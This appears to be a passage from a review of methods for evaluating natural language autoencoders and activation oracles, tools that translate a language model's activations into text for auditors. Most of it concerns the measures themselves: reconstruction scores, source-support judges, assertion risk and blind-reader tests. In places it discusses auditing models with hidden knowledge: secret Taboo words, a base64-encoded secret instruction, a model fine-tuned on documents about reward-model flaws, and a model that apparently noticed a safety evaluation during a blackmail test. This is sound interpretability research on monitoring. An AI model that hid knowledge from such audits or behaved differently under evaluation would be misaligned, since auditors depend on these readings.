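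They are right that the score alone can't establish what role an activation plays. That role depends partly on the later layers, which turn the activation into output, and the score doesn't involve those layers. If someone rewired them so that Texas had no effect on the output, the explanation in the Dallas example would reconstruct the activation exactly as well as before, but its claim about finding Austin would be false.

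Their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about a state's role goes too far, though, because elsewhere they allow that such claims can move the reconstruction. True claims might move it closer to the original activation, on average, than false ones do. The deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't settle this, since it covered only claims about the source text.

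In that experiment, false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the score depends on closeness to the text rather than on truth. But a related false claim is often partly true. For example, a claim that names the wrong Joseon king still gets the dynasty right. A score that depended on partial truth would therefore also be higher for related false claims than for unrelated ones.

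They propose putting the two kinds of content in separate fields and marking claims about the state's role as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They would also publish the error rate on claims that people can check, and treat it as the minimum error rate for claims that people can't check. Separate fields would help even readers who reject the argument. The minimum depends on an assumption, since they note that nothing guarantees that explanations are wrong equally often about the text and about the model's processing.

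### The input, or the explainer's own knowledge

An explanation can meet one of these standards even if the explainer didn't get the answer from the target model. In the Dallas example, an explainer that recovered only the word "Dallas" could supply Texas and Austin from its own training, as any large language model could. The explanation would match a reference description and agree with a probe, and an intervention would confirm it, but the explainer would have written the same thing if the target model had never computed that Dallas is in Texas.

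Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how serious this problem is. They call information privileged if someone can get it only by inspecting the model's internals, and not by prompting the model. They studied two kinds of explainer, using models with about eight billion parameters:

- an explainer trained on the LatentQA data, which receives the activations of every token in the source text;
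- Patchscopes, which needs no training in this setting and inserts a single activation into a copy of the model while the copy completes a prompt. It gets one attempt for each layer where the activation can go in, and Li and colleagues marked it right if any attempt contained the answer.

The first test, taken from earlier work, consisted of questions about facts such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. The baseline was the same model, given the source text and the question in ordinary words, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 64% for the baseline, 64% for the LatentQA explainer and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%, respectively.

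The LatentQA explainer beat the Llama baseline on two of the six tasks, both about athletes. But a model can evidently do well on this test without any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full input would probably also score highly on all five of their own evaluations, so they use the evaluations only to compare one NLA with another.

The baseline is given the source text and an explainer isn't, so Li and colleagues tested whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15. Given the activations of every token, it recovered test sentences almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text and again averaged about 64% over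 the six tasks. An explainer could therefore do equally well by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

Recovery from a single activation was much worse, with BLEU scores of 6 to 13 for Llama. One test sentence had a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", which was recovered as "moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". This resembles the mistakes NLAs make, where the kind of statement is right but the name is wrong. NLAs read one activation at a time, so they are more likely to recover the gist of the text than its exact words. The gist was still useful in this test. Llama's answers from the better set of single-activation recoveries were right about 30% of the time, not far below the 38% that Patchscopes reached with its many attempts.

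### Facts that the explainer doesn't know

These experiments show that the tests were weak, but an explainer might still convey privileged information that the tests failed to measure. To find out, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target model had learned. They made up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on about 36,000 short biographies and interviews of these people. In the test, the target model was given only "My name is" and a name, and the explainer had to supply the facts.

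Li and colleagues used three versions of the data. In the first, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, they shuffled the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, they invented both the names and the facts, where Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the results for country of origin with Llama. The baseline again had only the text.

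| Facts that the target model learned | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LatentQA explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Wholly invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA explainer did well only when the name suggested the answer. Li and colleagues also compared its answers about the shuffled model with the original facts, which that model had never learned, and 94% of the answers matched. So when the explainer received activations from a model that had learned Mohammad Aziz was French, it nearly always gave the country his name suggests.

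Patchscopes scored higher on some of the other shuffled facts, with 24% for favourite sport and 27% for board game. But a model without access to the activations reached 19% on both when Li and colleagues gave it the same number of attempts, so most of Patchscopes' accuracy on these facts probably came from repeated guessing.

The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the invented facts, since it gave the right country 86% of the time when prompted directly. But it may not have retrieved them while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't call for facts such as his favourite sport. If the activations didn't contain the facts, no explainer could have found them there.

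Li and colleagues trained linear probes on activations for a larger set of invented people. The probes were right only 18% to 38% of the time, with at most ten possible answers per question. This is weak evidence either way, because the probes were trained on only 160 people. The 94% result doesn't have this ambiguity, since an explainer that depended on the activation should not have had a confident answer if the activation didn't contain the country.

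Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the explainer had knowledge that the target model lacked. They trained explainers on invented people, then tested them on activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on those people. An explainer that only translated activations should have scored zero, but the LatentQA explainer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. With at most ten possible answers, guessing would score roughly 10%, so the lowest scores may be luck, but none of the correct answers could have come from the target model's knowledge.

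This evidence covers only small models and two methods, neither of them an NLA. Other explainers have done better. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles with broader training recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model. Their Taboo result is also hard to attribute to information already in the oracle, which had no source other than the activations for each model's secret word.

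In another of their tests, the target model received a secret instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. The oracle identified the secret 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This test does less to rule out the oracle working out the secret itself, because the encoded instruction was part of the text and the oracle might have recovered and decoded it.

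NLAs can have the same problem because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The NLA's explanations mentioned these flaws, although its own training data included none of the documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had this knowledge in its weights. An auditor could learn from the explanations what the altered model knew, but not necessarily what a particular activation encoded.

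A comparison between layers suggests that the activation did matter. An NLA trained on a later layer of the same model did not produce the reward-model terms, and earlier research had found no features for them at later layers either. If the verbalizer's output had come only from its prior knowledge, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

Better tests would be harder to pass using only the text or general knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the same point about monitoring: reading a model's internals can give a monitor an advantage over the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle.

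To write questions for training oracles, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 divide a target model's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then ask something about the later part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. The later text supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to guess what the activation encodes. However, the method depends on Sonnet's judgement of what is hard to infer from the earlier text.

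Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the target model and the explainer give different answers. If the explainer switches to the target model's answer when it receives the activations, it is probably using them. Pairing models from different families would be a natural way to find such disagreements, but explainers don't yet work well across families. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six factual tasks, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama explainer. They say inadequate training may partly explain the low scores.

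## How are an explanation's claims checked against the source text?

Every activation comes from some source text, so an explanation can always be checked against that text. A source-support judge is a language model that reads both and decides whether the text supports each claim in the explanation. It can catch claims with no basis in what the target model read, which by one count make up more than three quarters of the checkable claims that open NLAs produce.

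### Origins in fact-checking

The method began as a way to check chatbots' facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write short biographies and found that whole sentences were too coarse a unit to mark. A sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported information with unsupported. They therefore split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and gave it the score

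score = (atomic facts that the reference source supports) / (all atomic facts)

They asked only whether Wikipedia supported a fact, not whether the fact was true, because sources can conflict. This makes the method easy to adapt to activation explanations, with the source text in place of Wikipedia. The labelling is also fairly repeatable. Two people who labelled the same biographies agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written them.

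Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that much of what models write, such as advice and opinions, can't be verified. They extract only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state in enough detail to identify it. They also found that an earlier tool split text too finely. For example, it extracted four claims from one statement about Longwood House: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. That statement could therefore count four times.

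Song and colleagues had three people compare 320 claims with web search results to see how often each label would apply. The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and neither supported nor contradicted 42%. Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged the last two groups into one category, "unsupported".

### The judge's procedure

Lek and colleagues adapted both methods to NLAs. Their judge is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they run without written reasoning and with random sampling switched off. It receives the explanation and the source text up to the point of the activation. The procedure has four steps:

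1. The judge splits the explanation into distinct atomic claims.
2. It labels each claim. A claim is *supported* if the source text states or reasonably implies it, *contradicted* if something in the source text is incompatible with it, and *unsupported* if neither holds. The label *not assessed* is for predictions about later text and statements about the target model's hidden computation.
3. For each supported or contradicted claim, the judge quotes the exact words in the source text that justify the label.
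4. Two figures summarise the labels:

assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

confabulated token coverage = (tokens in contradicted or unsupported claims) / (tokens in the explanation)

A token that belongs to two such claims counts only once.

The excerpt about Jonn Hart, whose real name in the source text is Di'Jonn Grizzell, is short enough to score by hand. It contains three wrong names, all attributed to the text's final clause, and a claim that this clause "requires a period or continuation". Lek and colleagues report that their judge marked the invented names as contradicted. The other labels here follow from their rules.

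| Claim | Evidence in the source text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The final clause gives somebody's real name | "his real name is" | supported |
| The name is Kristopher Ellis | "Di'Jonn Grizzell" | contradicted |
| The name is Scott Gellell | "Di'Jonn Grizzell" | contradicted |
| The name is Tracy Ellzell | "Di'Jonn Grizzell" | contradicted |
| A full stop or more text comes next | none needed | not assessed |

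Three of the four assessed claims are contradicted, so the assertion risk is 75%. The three false clauses take up 21 of the excerpt's 29 words, so coverage is about 72%, counting words instead of tokens.

Both figures depend on how the judge divides the text. If it treated the three names as one false claim, the assertion risk would fall to 50% and coverage would stay the same. If it attached each false claim only to the name, coverage would fall to 21% (6 of 29 words) and the risk would stay at 75%. Having both figures helps because a different division often changes only one of them.

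A claim that Hart comes from California would be "unsupported", like "Texas" in the Dallas example, even if it were true and the target model had recalled it. Assertion risk therefore doesn't measure how often claims are false. The quotation rule requires the judge to justify a "supported" or "contradicted" label with evidence, but not an "unsupported" one, so an overly strict judge could use "unsupported" freely.

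### How much of an explanation lacks support

Lek and colleagues applied the judge to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and to three they trained themselves with the same recipe. The source texts came from 12 classification tasks, including topic, sentiment and verb tense, with 112 texts per task. For each text, the NLA generated an explanation of at most 150 tokens for the activation at the last token.

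| NLA | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |
| Retrained, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| Retrained, Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 44.2% |
| Retrained, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 41.5% |

The released Qwen NLA did worst, with the source text supporting only about one in fourteen of its assessed claims. The two larger released models did better than the two smaller ones, though four NLAs are too few to establish a trend. These explanations were still useful, since a blind reader could answer most questions about the source text from them.

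Assertion risk and coverage sometimes rank models differently. The retrained Apertus NLA has a higher assertion risk than either of the larger released models but much lower coverage. Its unsupported claims may be shorter, or more of its text may consist of predictions, which can't count as confabulated.

Some of the source texts are very short, like the single sentence about Jonn Hart. Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on web documents of at least 128 tokens, so a verbalizer may have learned to describe a wider context even when there is none. A one-sentence text also supports fewer claims than a page does. Both effects would raise the assertion risk, so it might be lower on the long transcripts that auditors read.

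### The course of training

Lek and colleagues also tracked their three NLAs during training. They combined assertion risk R with the number of writing defects per explanation D, which a separate judge counts, into one index:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

Here t is the point in training, with t = 0 at the end of the supervised phase, so the index starts at 1. The explanations scored worse on this index as reconstruction improved, and its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

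These correlations are weaker evidence about false claims than they look. Over the second half of training, the three NLAs averaged 0.71 to 1.00 more writing defects per explanation than at the start, and they ended with about 1.4 to 1.6, so the number of defects must have at least roughly doubled. Assertion risk rose by no more than 11 percentage points and ended near 80%, a relative increase of less than a fifth. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from worse writing. And any two quantities that rise steadily during a training run will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring these problems.

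The rise in assertion risk differs from what two other groups found using much the same method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate of false claims in their own runs, which they took as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't reward confabulation directly. Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations of NLAs for Qwen3-8B, including claim accuracy, improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds.

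| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Bazzani and Mossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Claude models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, for the claim-by-claim analysis | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Texts | similar to pretraining data | 12 classification tasks | 668 web documents, 332 chats |
| What counts as an error | a verifiable claim that is false | a contradicted or unsupported claim | a claim about the text that is incorrect |
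| Change in training | error rate roughly flat | error rate rose | accuracy improved early |

Different definitions of an error could explain much of the difference between the reported rates. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, of which the source text supports three, contradicts two and leaves five open. Lek and colleagues' assertion risk would be 70%, because it counts both the contradicted and the open claims. Bazzani and Mossing divide only by the claims that their judge grades as correct or incorrect. If the judge left the five open claims ungraded, their error rate would be two out of five, or 40%.

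It is often unclear which claims are open. "The text mentions a king named Jungjong" is false if the name never appears, because the judge has the whole text. "The author admires Jungjong" might be true even if the author never says so. Min and colleagues had the same difficulty with Wikipedia. In a sample of 30 unsupported facts from one system, about 43% contradicted a particular sentence. Another 23% were errors that a reader could spot only by reading the whole page, often because the page lacked something it should have contained if the fact were true. Two careful judges could easily classify such cases differently.

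The groups' definitions explain the direction of change less well, since each group presumably used the same one throughout a run. They would matter if training changed the mix of errors. For example, if contradictions became rarer while unsupported additions became more common, one measure could improve as the other got worse.

The descriptions used in the supervised phase may matter too. Lek and colleagues used descriptions by a Qwen model, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5. Zhang and Turner showed that these initial descriptions strongly affect what an NLA later writes. The explanations from their normally trained NLA also became less plausible during training, which fits Lek and colleagues' result better than the other two.

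Nobody has published a test that would settle the matter, such as running all three judges on the same explanations from the same checkpoints. Until someone does, comparing error rates within one of these studies is safer than comparing them between studies. Lek and colleagues' scores for the released NLAs at least show that the high error rates aren't limited to their own training runs.

### Themes and details

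Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that thematic claims are true more often than specific ones. They checked explanations claim by claim, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged how specific each claim was. The most general claims described a theme, for instance that the text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. More specific claims named a person or thing, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, and the most specific cited details such as supposed quotations.

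Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA's explanation of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is the Korean name of the Joseon dynasty's official annals, so a model processing a text about Joseon records could easily represent the title in its activations. A source-support judge must still count the claim as an error, and assertion risk gives it the same weight as a fabricated claim unrelated to the text.

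Repetition can also help indicate whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so in practice they trust repeated claims more than isolated ones.

Bauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in activation oracles when they sampled ten answers from the same activations. On the task of naming a Taboo model's secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of the ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time. Agreement is useful evidence because random inventions tend to vary, but it is less useful for catching a consistent mistake, such as a private code in which "market" always stands for a forest.

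### Vague explanations

An explainer can avoid false claims by giving very little information. For example, "This is a text about an event" is true of many texts and has an assertion risk of zero. Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their own score, which goes up if a model declines to answer or includes fewer facts.

Song and colleagues addressed it by adding a measure of recall. Let S be the number of supported claims in a text, C the number of all its claims, and K the median number of claims in comparable texts. Then

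precision P = S/C

recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose K is 8. An explanation whose only claim is supported has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.125, so its F1@K is 0.22. An explanation that makes ten claims, six of them supported, scores 0.67. The first explanation does better on assertion risk, at 0% versus 40%.

This penalises short explanations but not necessarily vague ones, since eight vague claims would score a perfect 1 if the source text supported them all. Vague claims are also easier to support from a source text than from the web, because a judge with the whole text can usually find something that fits a general description. Song and colleagues' annotators, who checked claims against the web, couldn't confirm that an unnamed "systematic review" had appeared in a certain journal because they couldn't tell which review the claim meant.

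Bazzani and Mossing saw explanations become vaguer when they penalised false claims throughout training. One of their source texts announces an event by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly connected the event with UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Dropping the false names is an improvement, but nothing specific replaced them. A source-support judge would score the second explanation higher, although a reader learns hardly anything from it that the first didn't convey.

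Users of activation oracles had already complained about vagueness. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) questioned an oracle about the activations Qwen3-32B produced while reasoning through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Across 77 probes of 33 reasoning transcripts, Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. When asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to almost any mathematics problem.

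The oracle's specific claims were sometimes badly wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, its explanation was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, its explanation included the number of eggs laid by two hens.

In another test, Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, where one version was complete and the other lacked a necessary fact, and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. It answered yes for 78% of the probes on incomplete problems and 59% of the probes on complete ones, and it never correctly named the missing fact. A judge who marked only the vague claim that information was missing would have given the oracle credit for an answer it often gave for complete problems too.

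### AObench

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests for activation oracles, partly in response to these complaints. Several tests have a known answer. For example, the oracle must name a Taboo model's secret word, predict the numbers in a calculation, or identify the answer the target model would give to an exam question if it had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. Others test whether the oracle detects that the model is about to revise its reasoning or is telling the user what they want to hear.

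For yes/no questions, Bauer and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the oracle's leaning towards "yes" separates true cases from false ones. AUC doesn't depend on a particular cut-off, which matters because their Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, but an AUC of 0.83.

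In the hallucination test, a judge checks whether the oracle invents specific details that the context doesn't support. In the specificity test, a judge checks whether the oracle's description is concrete, particular to the problem and falsifiable. These two tests are meant to be read together, because an oracle that gives only generic answers should do well on the first and badly on the second.

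Bauer and colleagues used AObench to compare successive changes to the training of an oracle for Qwen3-8B. They introduced questions about the model's later reasoning, trained on text that the model itself had written, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and added the activations with greater strength. Each version trained on 50 million tokens. With higher scores better throughout, the results were:

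| Score | Change |
|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 68.8% to 84.6% |
| Specificity, adjusted for chance | 0.076 to 0.205 |
| AObench overall, adjusted for chance | 0.244 to 0.435 |

The first row doesn't show that the number of counted hallucinations rose at first when Bauer and colleagues introduced the new questions. They attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which a judge can more easily recognise as wrong. Someone who looked only at the hallucination score might have rejected the change that contributed most to the overall improvement.

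The 84.6% is an average of four tests, not the share of the oracle's claims that were true. Only one of the tests checks directly for invented details. The others check whether the oracle identifies the subject of the problem, notices missing information and predicts hidden numbers. Specificity more than doubled but remained low. Bauer and colleagues warn that a judge of vagueness needs a careful prompt and manual spot checks.

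Another AObench test can expose vague answers without relying on a judge to decide what counts as vague. The oracle receives activations from identical tokens preceded by different text, and it passes if its answers differ meaningfully, so a stock answer fails. Jakkli and colleagues had earlier tried a similar test, forcing the same words into the model's reasoning on a complete and an incomplete problem. Their oracle gave the same yes-or-no verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

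### Writing quality

An explanation can be accurate and specific but still hard to use if it is badly written. Lek and colleagues assess this with a separate judge that receives only the explanation. It looks for three kinds of defect:

- clarity: obscure wording, or malformed or unfinished sentences;
- coherence: statements that conflict with each other;
- economy: needless repetition or filler.

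The judge must quote the passage that contains each defect, and the defect counts only if those exact words appear in the explanation. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had 2.45 defects per explanation, and the one for Gemma-3-12B had 1.78. The retrained versions had 1.63 and 1.38. These counts are not adjusted for length, so a longer explanation has more room for defects. An explanation that reaches the 150-token limit may also end mid-sentence, which could itself count as a defect.

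The Jonn Hart explanation fails the source-support judge because none of the three names matches the source text. It also fails the writing judge, which doesn't have the right name to compare against, because one person is unlikely to have three different real names. Inconsistency can therefore be a sign of a false claim even without the source text, but a false claim that is stated consistently would go unnoticed.

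Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily during training, which they consider unsurprising because nothing in the reward favours good writing. The decline may be partly due to the logarithm they applied to the reward, originally to limit the influence of a few very large errors. In informal experiments without the logarithm, explanations were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE, though training was slower.

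### Claims that the judge leaves out

Assertion risk may leave out a large part of an explanation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude write the descriptions for the supervised phase, they asked it to end each one with the role of the last token and what must follow. NLAs still end their explanations this way. In the Korean language programme example, the last paragraph of the ordinary explanation is mostly about what might come after "the awareness of". The judge labels such predictions "not assessed", so an explainer could lower its assertion risk by predicting more and describing less.

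Predictions are the easier part to include in this check. For training, Bazzani and Mossing use a judge that receives the text and four sampled continuations of it, so it can compare the explanation's predictions with what might follow.

Claims about hidden computation are harder to check because no text can confirm or refute them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their findings about themes, details and repetition apply only to claims about the input.

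The boundary between the two kinds of claim can also depend on wording. In Anthropic's blackmail test, one explanation read "this is a safety evaluation context". A source-support judge would have left the claim unassessed if it had been worded as the model suspecting a safety evaluation. As written, it looks like a claim about the transcript, and if the transcript never mentions a test, the judge would probably label it unsupported. It would then count as a confabulation, even though auditors use NLAs to make this kind of discovery.

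## How much can a reader learn from the explanation alone?

The explanation that gives Jonn Hart three wrong names fails a check against the source text, but someone who had never read that text could still learn from the explanation that the text reveals a person's real name. This kind of usefulness can be measured with a blind reader, a judge (usually a language model) that receives an explanation and a question with a known answer, but never the source text. If the judge does better with the explanation than without it, the explanation must contain information about the answer. NLAs do well on this test even though most of their checkable claims lack support.

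### Questions with known answers

The test requires texts for which the answer is already known, such as film reviews that people have labelled positive or negative. The explainer describes an activation from each text without knowing the question. The blind reader then answers from the description, usually by choosing from a list, and the researcher counts the correct answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked their NLAs through training with five tests that have known answers. One test is about classifying the source text, and another is about traits of the user, such as gender or occupation. A third uses a transcript of about thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanation has to reveal which.

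Scores on all five tests rose during training for the NLAs of three Claude models, but some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, so the NLA could already convey most of what the reader used for this task before reinforcement learning began. FVE, by contrast, typically about doubles during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation or may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

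The Opus NLA had a lower FVE throughout than the NLAs for the two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ in too many ways for us to conclude much about the NLAs from this, but it suggests that FVE is a poor way to rank NLAs for different models by how much a reader can learn from them.

Lek and colleagues built a larger set of tests for open models, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the blind reader. It has three parts:

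- Classification: the reader identifies a property of the source text, such as its topic, sentiment, tense or language. There are 12 tasks with 1,344 texts in all, and each question has between 2 and 14 possible answers.
- Continuation: the reader picks the true next 32 tokens of a document from ten candidates, for 500 documents.
- Behaviour: the reader predicts whether the target model will answer a user, refuse, or ask for clarification, in 248 real conversations. The activation comes from the first token of the model's reply.

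The behaviour score is a macro-F1. It combines precision and recall into one score for each of the three outcomes and then averages the three scores, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

| NLA | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% |
| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% |
| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
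| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% |
| Retrained, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9% |
| Retrained, Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4% |
| Retrained, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6% |

A reader who knows only the topic can probably rule out most of the wrong candidates in the continuation task, so scores of 96% or more are less impressive than they look next to the 10% expected from guessing. Picking out one conversation from many is easy in the same way, and NLA explanations also score almost perfectly on that task. The behaviour scores vary more. With only 248 conversations, a few mistakes on a rare outcome can change a macro-F1 score a lot.

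### Useful and mostly false

The released Qwen NLA has an assertion risk of 92.6%, yet a blind reader answers nearly four in five classification questions correctly from its explanations. An example from Bazzani and Mossing shows how this can happen. The source text introduces a mix of new artists and ends with the tags "indie, folk, psychedelic". Their ordinary NLA describes a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", refers to a song called "Golden boy", and predicts another genre tag. Neither Washington nor the song appears in the passage they print.

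Suppose that a blind reader had to answer these questions from the explanation:

| Question | Reader's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the text about? | Indie music | correct |
| What form do the last words take? | A list of genres | correct |
| What is likely to come next? | Another genre | plausible |
| Where is the blog based? | Washington DC | unsupported |
| Which song does the text mention? | "Golden boy" | unsupported |

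Most of the questions in Lek and colleagues' tests resemble the first three, but their tasks about whether a text contains a particular name are more like the last two.

The two measures also differ because a reader needs only one true clause to answer a question about the subject, whereas assertion risk counts every claim. If each explanation had one true claim about its subject and nine invented details, assertion risk would be 90%, but a reader could still name the subject every time.

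Invented details may even help the reader. A made-up song title is good evidence that the text is about music, as long as the NLA invents song titles mainly for texts about music. A blind reader takes words in their ordinary sense, so a private code, such as "market" for a forest, would lead it to the wrong answer. In this respect it is a stricter test than the NLA's own reconstructor, which could learn such codes.

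Lek and colleagues' results suggest that much of the false material makes little difference to these scores. Their retrained NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has an assertion risk nine points lower than the released one, but the classification scores differ by only 0.3 points. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of text taken up by unsupported claims is about a third smaller in the retrained NLA, and the classification scores differ by half a point. A researcher who looked only at the reader's answers would have missed both improvements.

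A correct answer shows only that the explanation has enough information for that question, a limit similar to the one Šekrst and Geld see in reconstruction. An auditor can probably rely on an NLA to learn whether a model is processing a news report or a legal contract, but probably not to learn whose contract it is.

### Texts that are nearly alike

High accuracy may come from coarse cues such as the topic. To find out how much more the explanations convey, Lek and colleagues compare explanations of two very similar texts that give opposite answers to a question. Their example is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question "Who lent the book?"

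For the first text, the correct answer y is Alice. The matched explanation describes the activation from that text. The hard negative is the explanation of the other text. The reader answers once from each, and the hard-negative separation compares the probabilities that it gives to the correct answer:

separation = log [ p(y | matched) / p(y | hard negative) ]

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If both explanations mention only that somebody lent a book, the two probabilities are equal and the separation is zero, because a topic that both explanations convey adds nothing to the separation.

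Lek and colleagues split the separation into two parts by adding a third condition, in which the reader gets no explanation:

gain = log [ p(y | matched) / p(y | none) ]

penalty = log [ p(y | none) / p(y | hard negative) ]

The gain measures how much the right explanation helps, and the penalty measures how much the wrong one misleads. Adding them cancels p(y | none) and leaves the separation. The probabilities below are invented, with 0.5 for a reader with no explanation.

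| Matched explanation | Hard negative | p(Alice), matched | p(Alice), hard negative | Gain | Penalty | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lent a book | Bob lent a book | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| Somebody lent a book | Somebody lent a book | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob lent a book | Bob lent a book | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

In the last row, the NLA names Bob regardless of the text. The penalty is as large as in the first row, but the matched explanation is false, and the loss exactly cancels the penalty.

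For the real test, Lek and colleagues took 658 pairs of similarly worded texts from their classification data, each with a question that the two texts answer differently. They asked the reader each question with the answers in both orders, to control for any bias toward the first option. The separation was 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the supervised phase and reached 1.2 to 2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates of reinforcement learning. This means the correct answer was about two or three times as probable with the matched explanation as with the hard negative after the supervised phase, and between three and eleven times as probable after those updates.

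Most of this came from the penalty, which rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats, while the gain rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. The arithmetic alone produces this imbalance, so we can't conclude from it that explanations mislead more than they inform. A reader who starts by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.5 can at most double it, so the gain can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty has no upper limit, because that probability can fall towards zero.

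The two parts also depend on the same explanations, since each text's matched explanation is the hard negative for its twin. If the reader gives probability p to the correct answer for each text when shown its matched explanation, it gives that answer 1 − p when shown the twin's. The gain is then log 2p and the penalty is −log 2(1 − p), which is larger unless p = 0.5. The penalty's size therefore mostly reflects the reader's confidence.

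These results show that NLAs convey more than the topic. They are compatible with the near-chance result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, which tested whether the reconstructor scored the original explanation of an activation above a copy with one falsified claim. Here the NLA explains two different activations, and its explanations differ in ways that a reader can use.

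### Knowledge that the target model can't report

A language model could answer most of these questions from the source text, without seeing an explanation. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for questions that the target model answers badly from the text. They chose three attributes that should help a model predict the next word, but that a chat assistant probably hasn't been trained to report.

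| Attribute | Texts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
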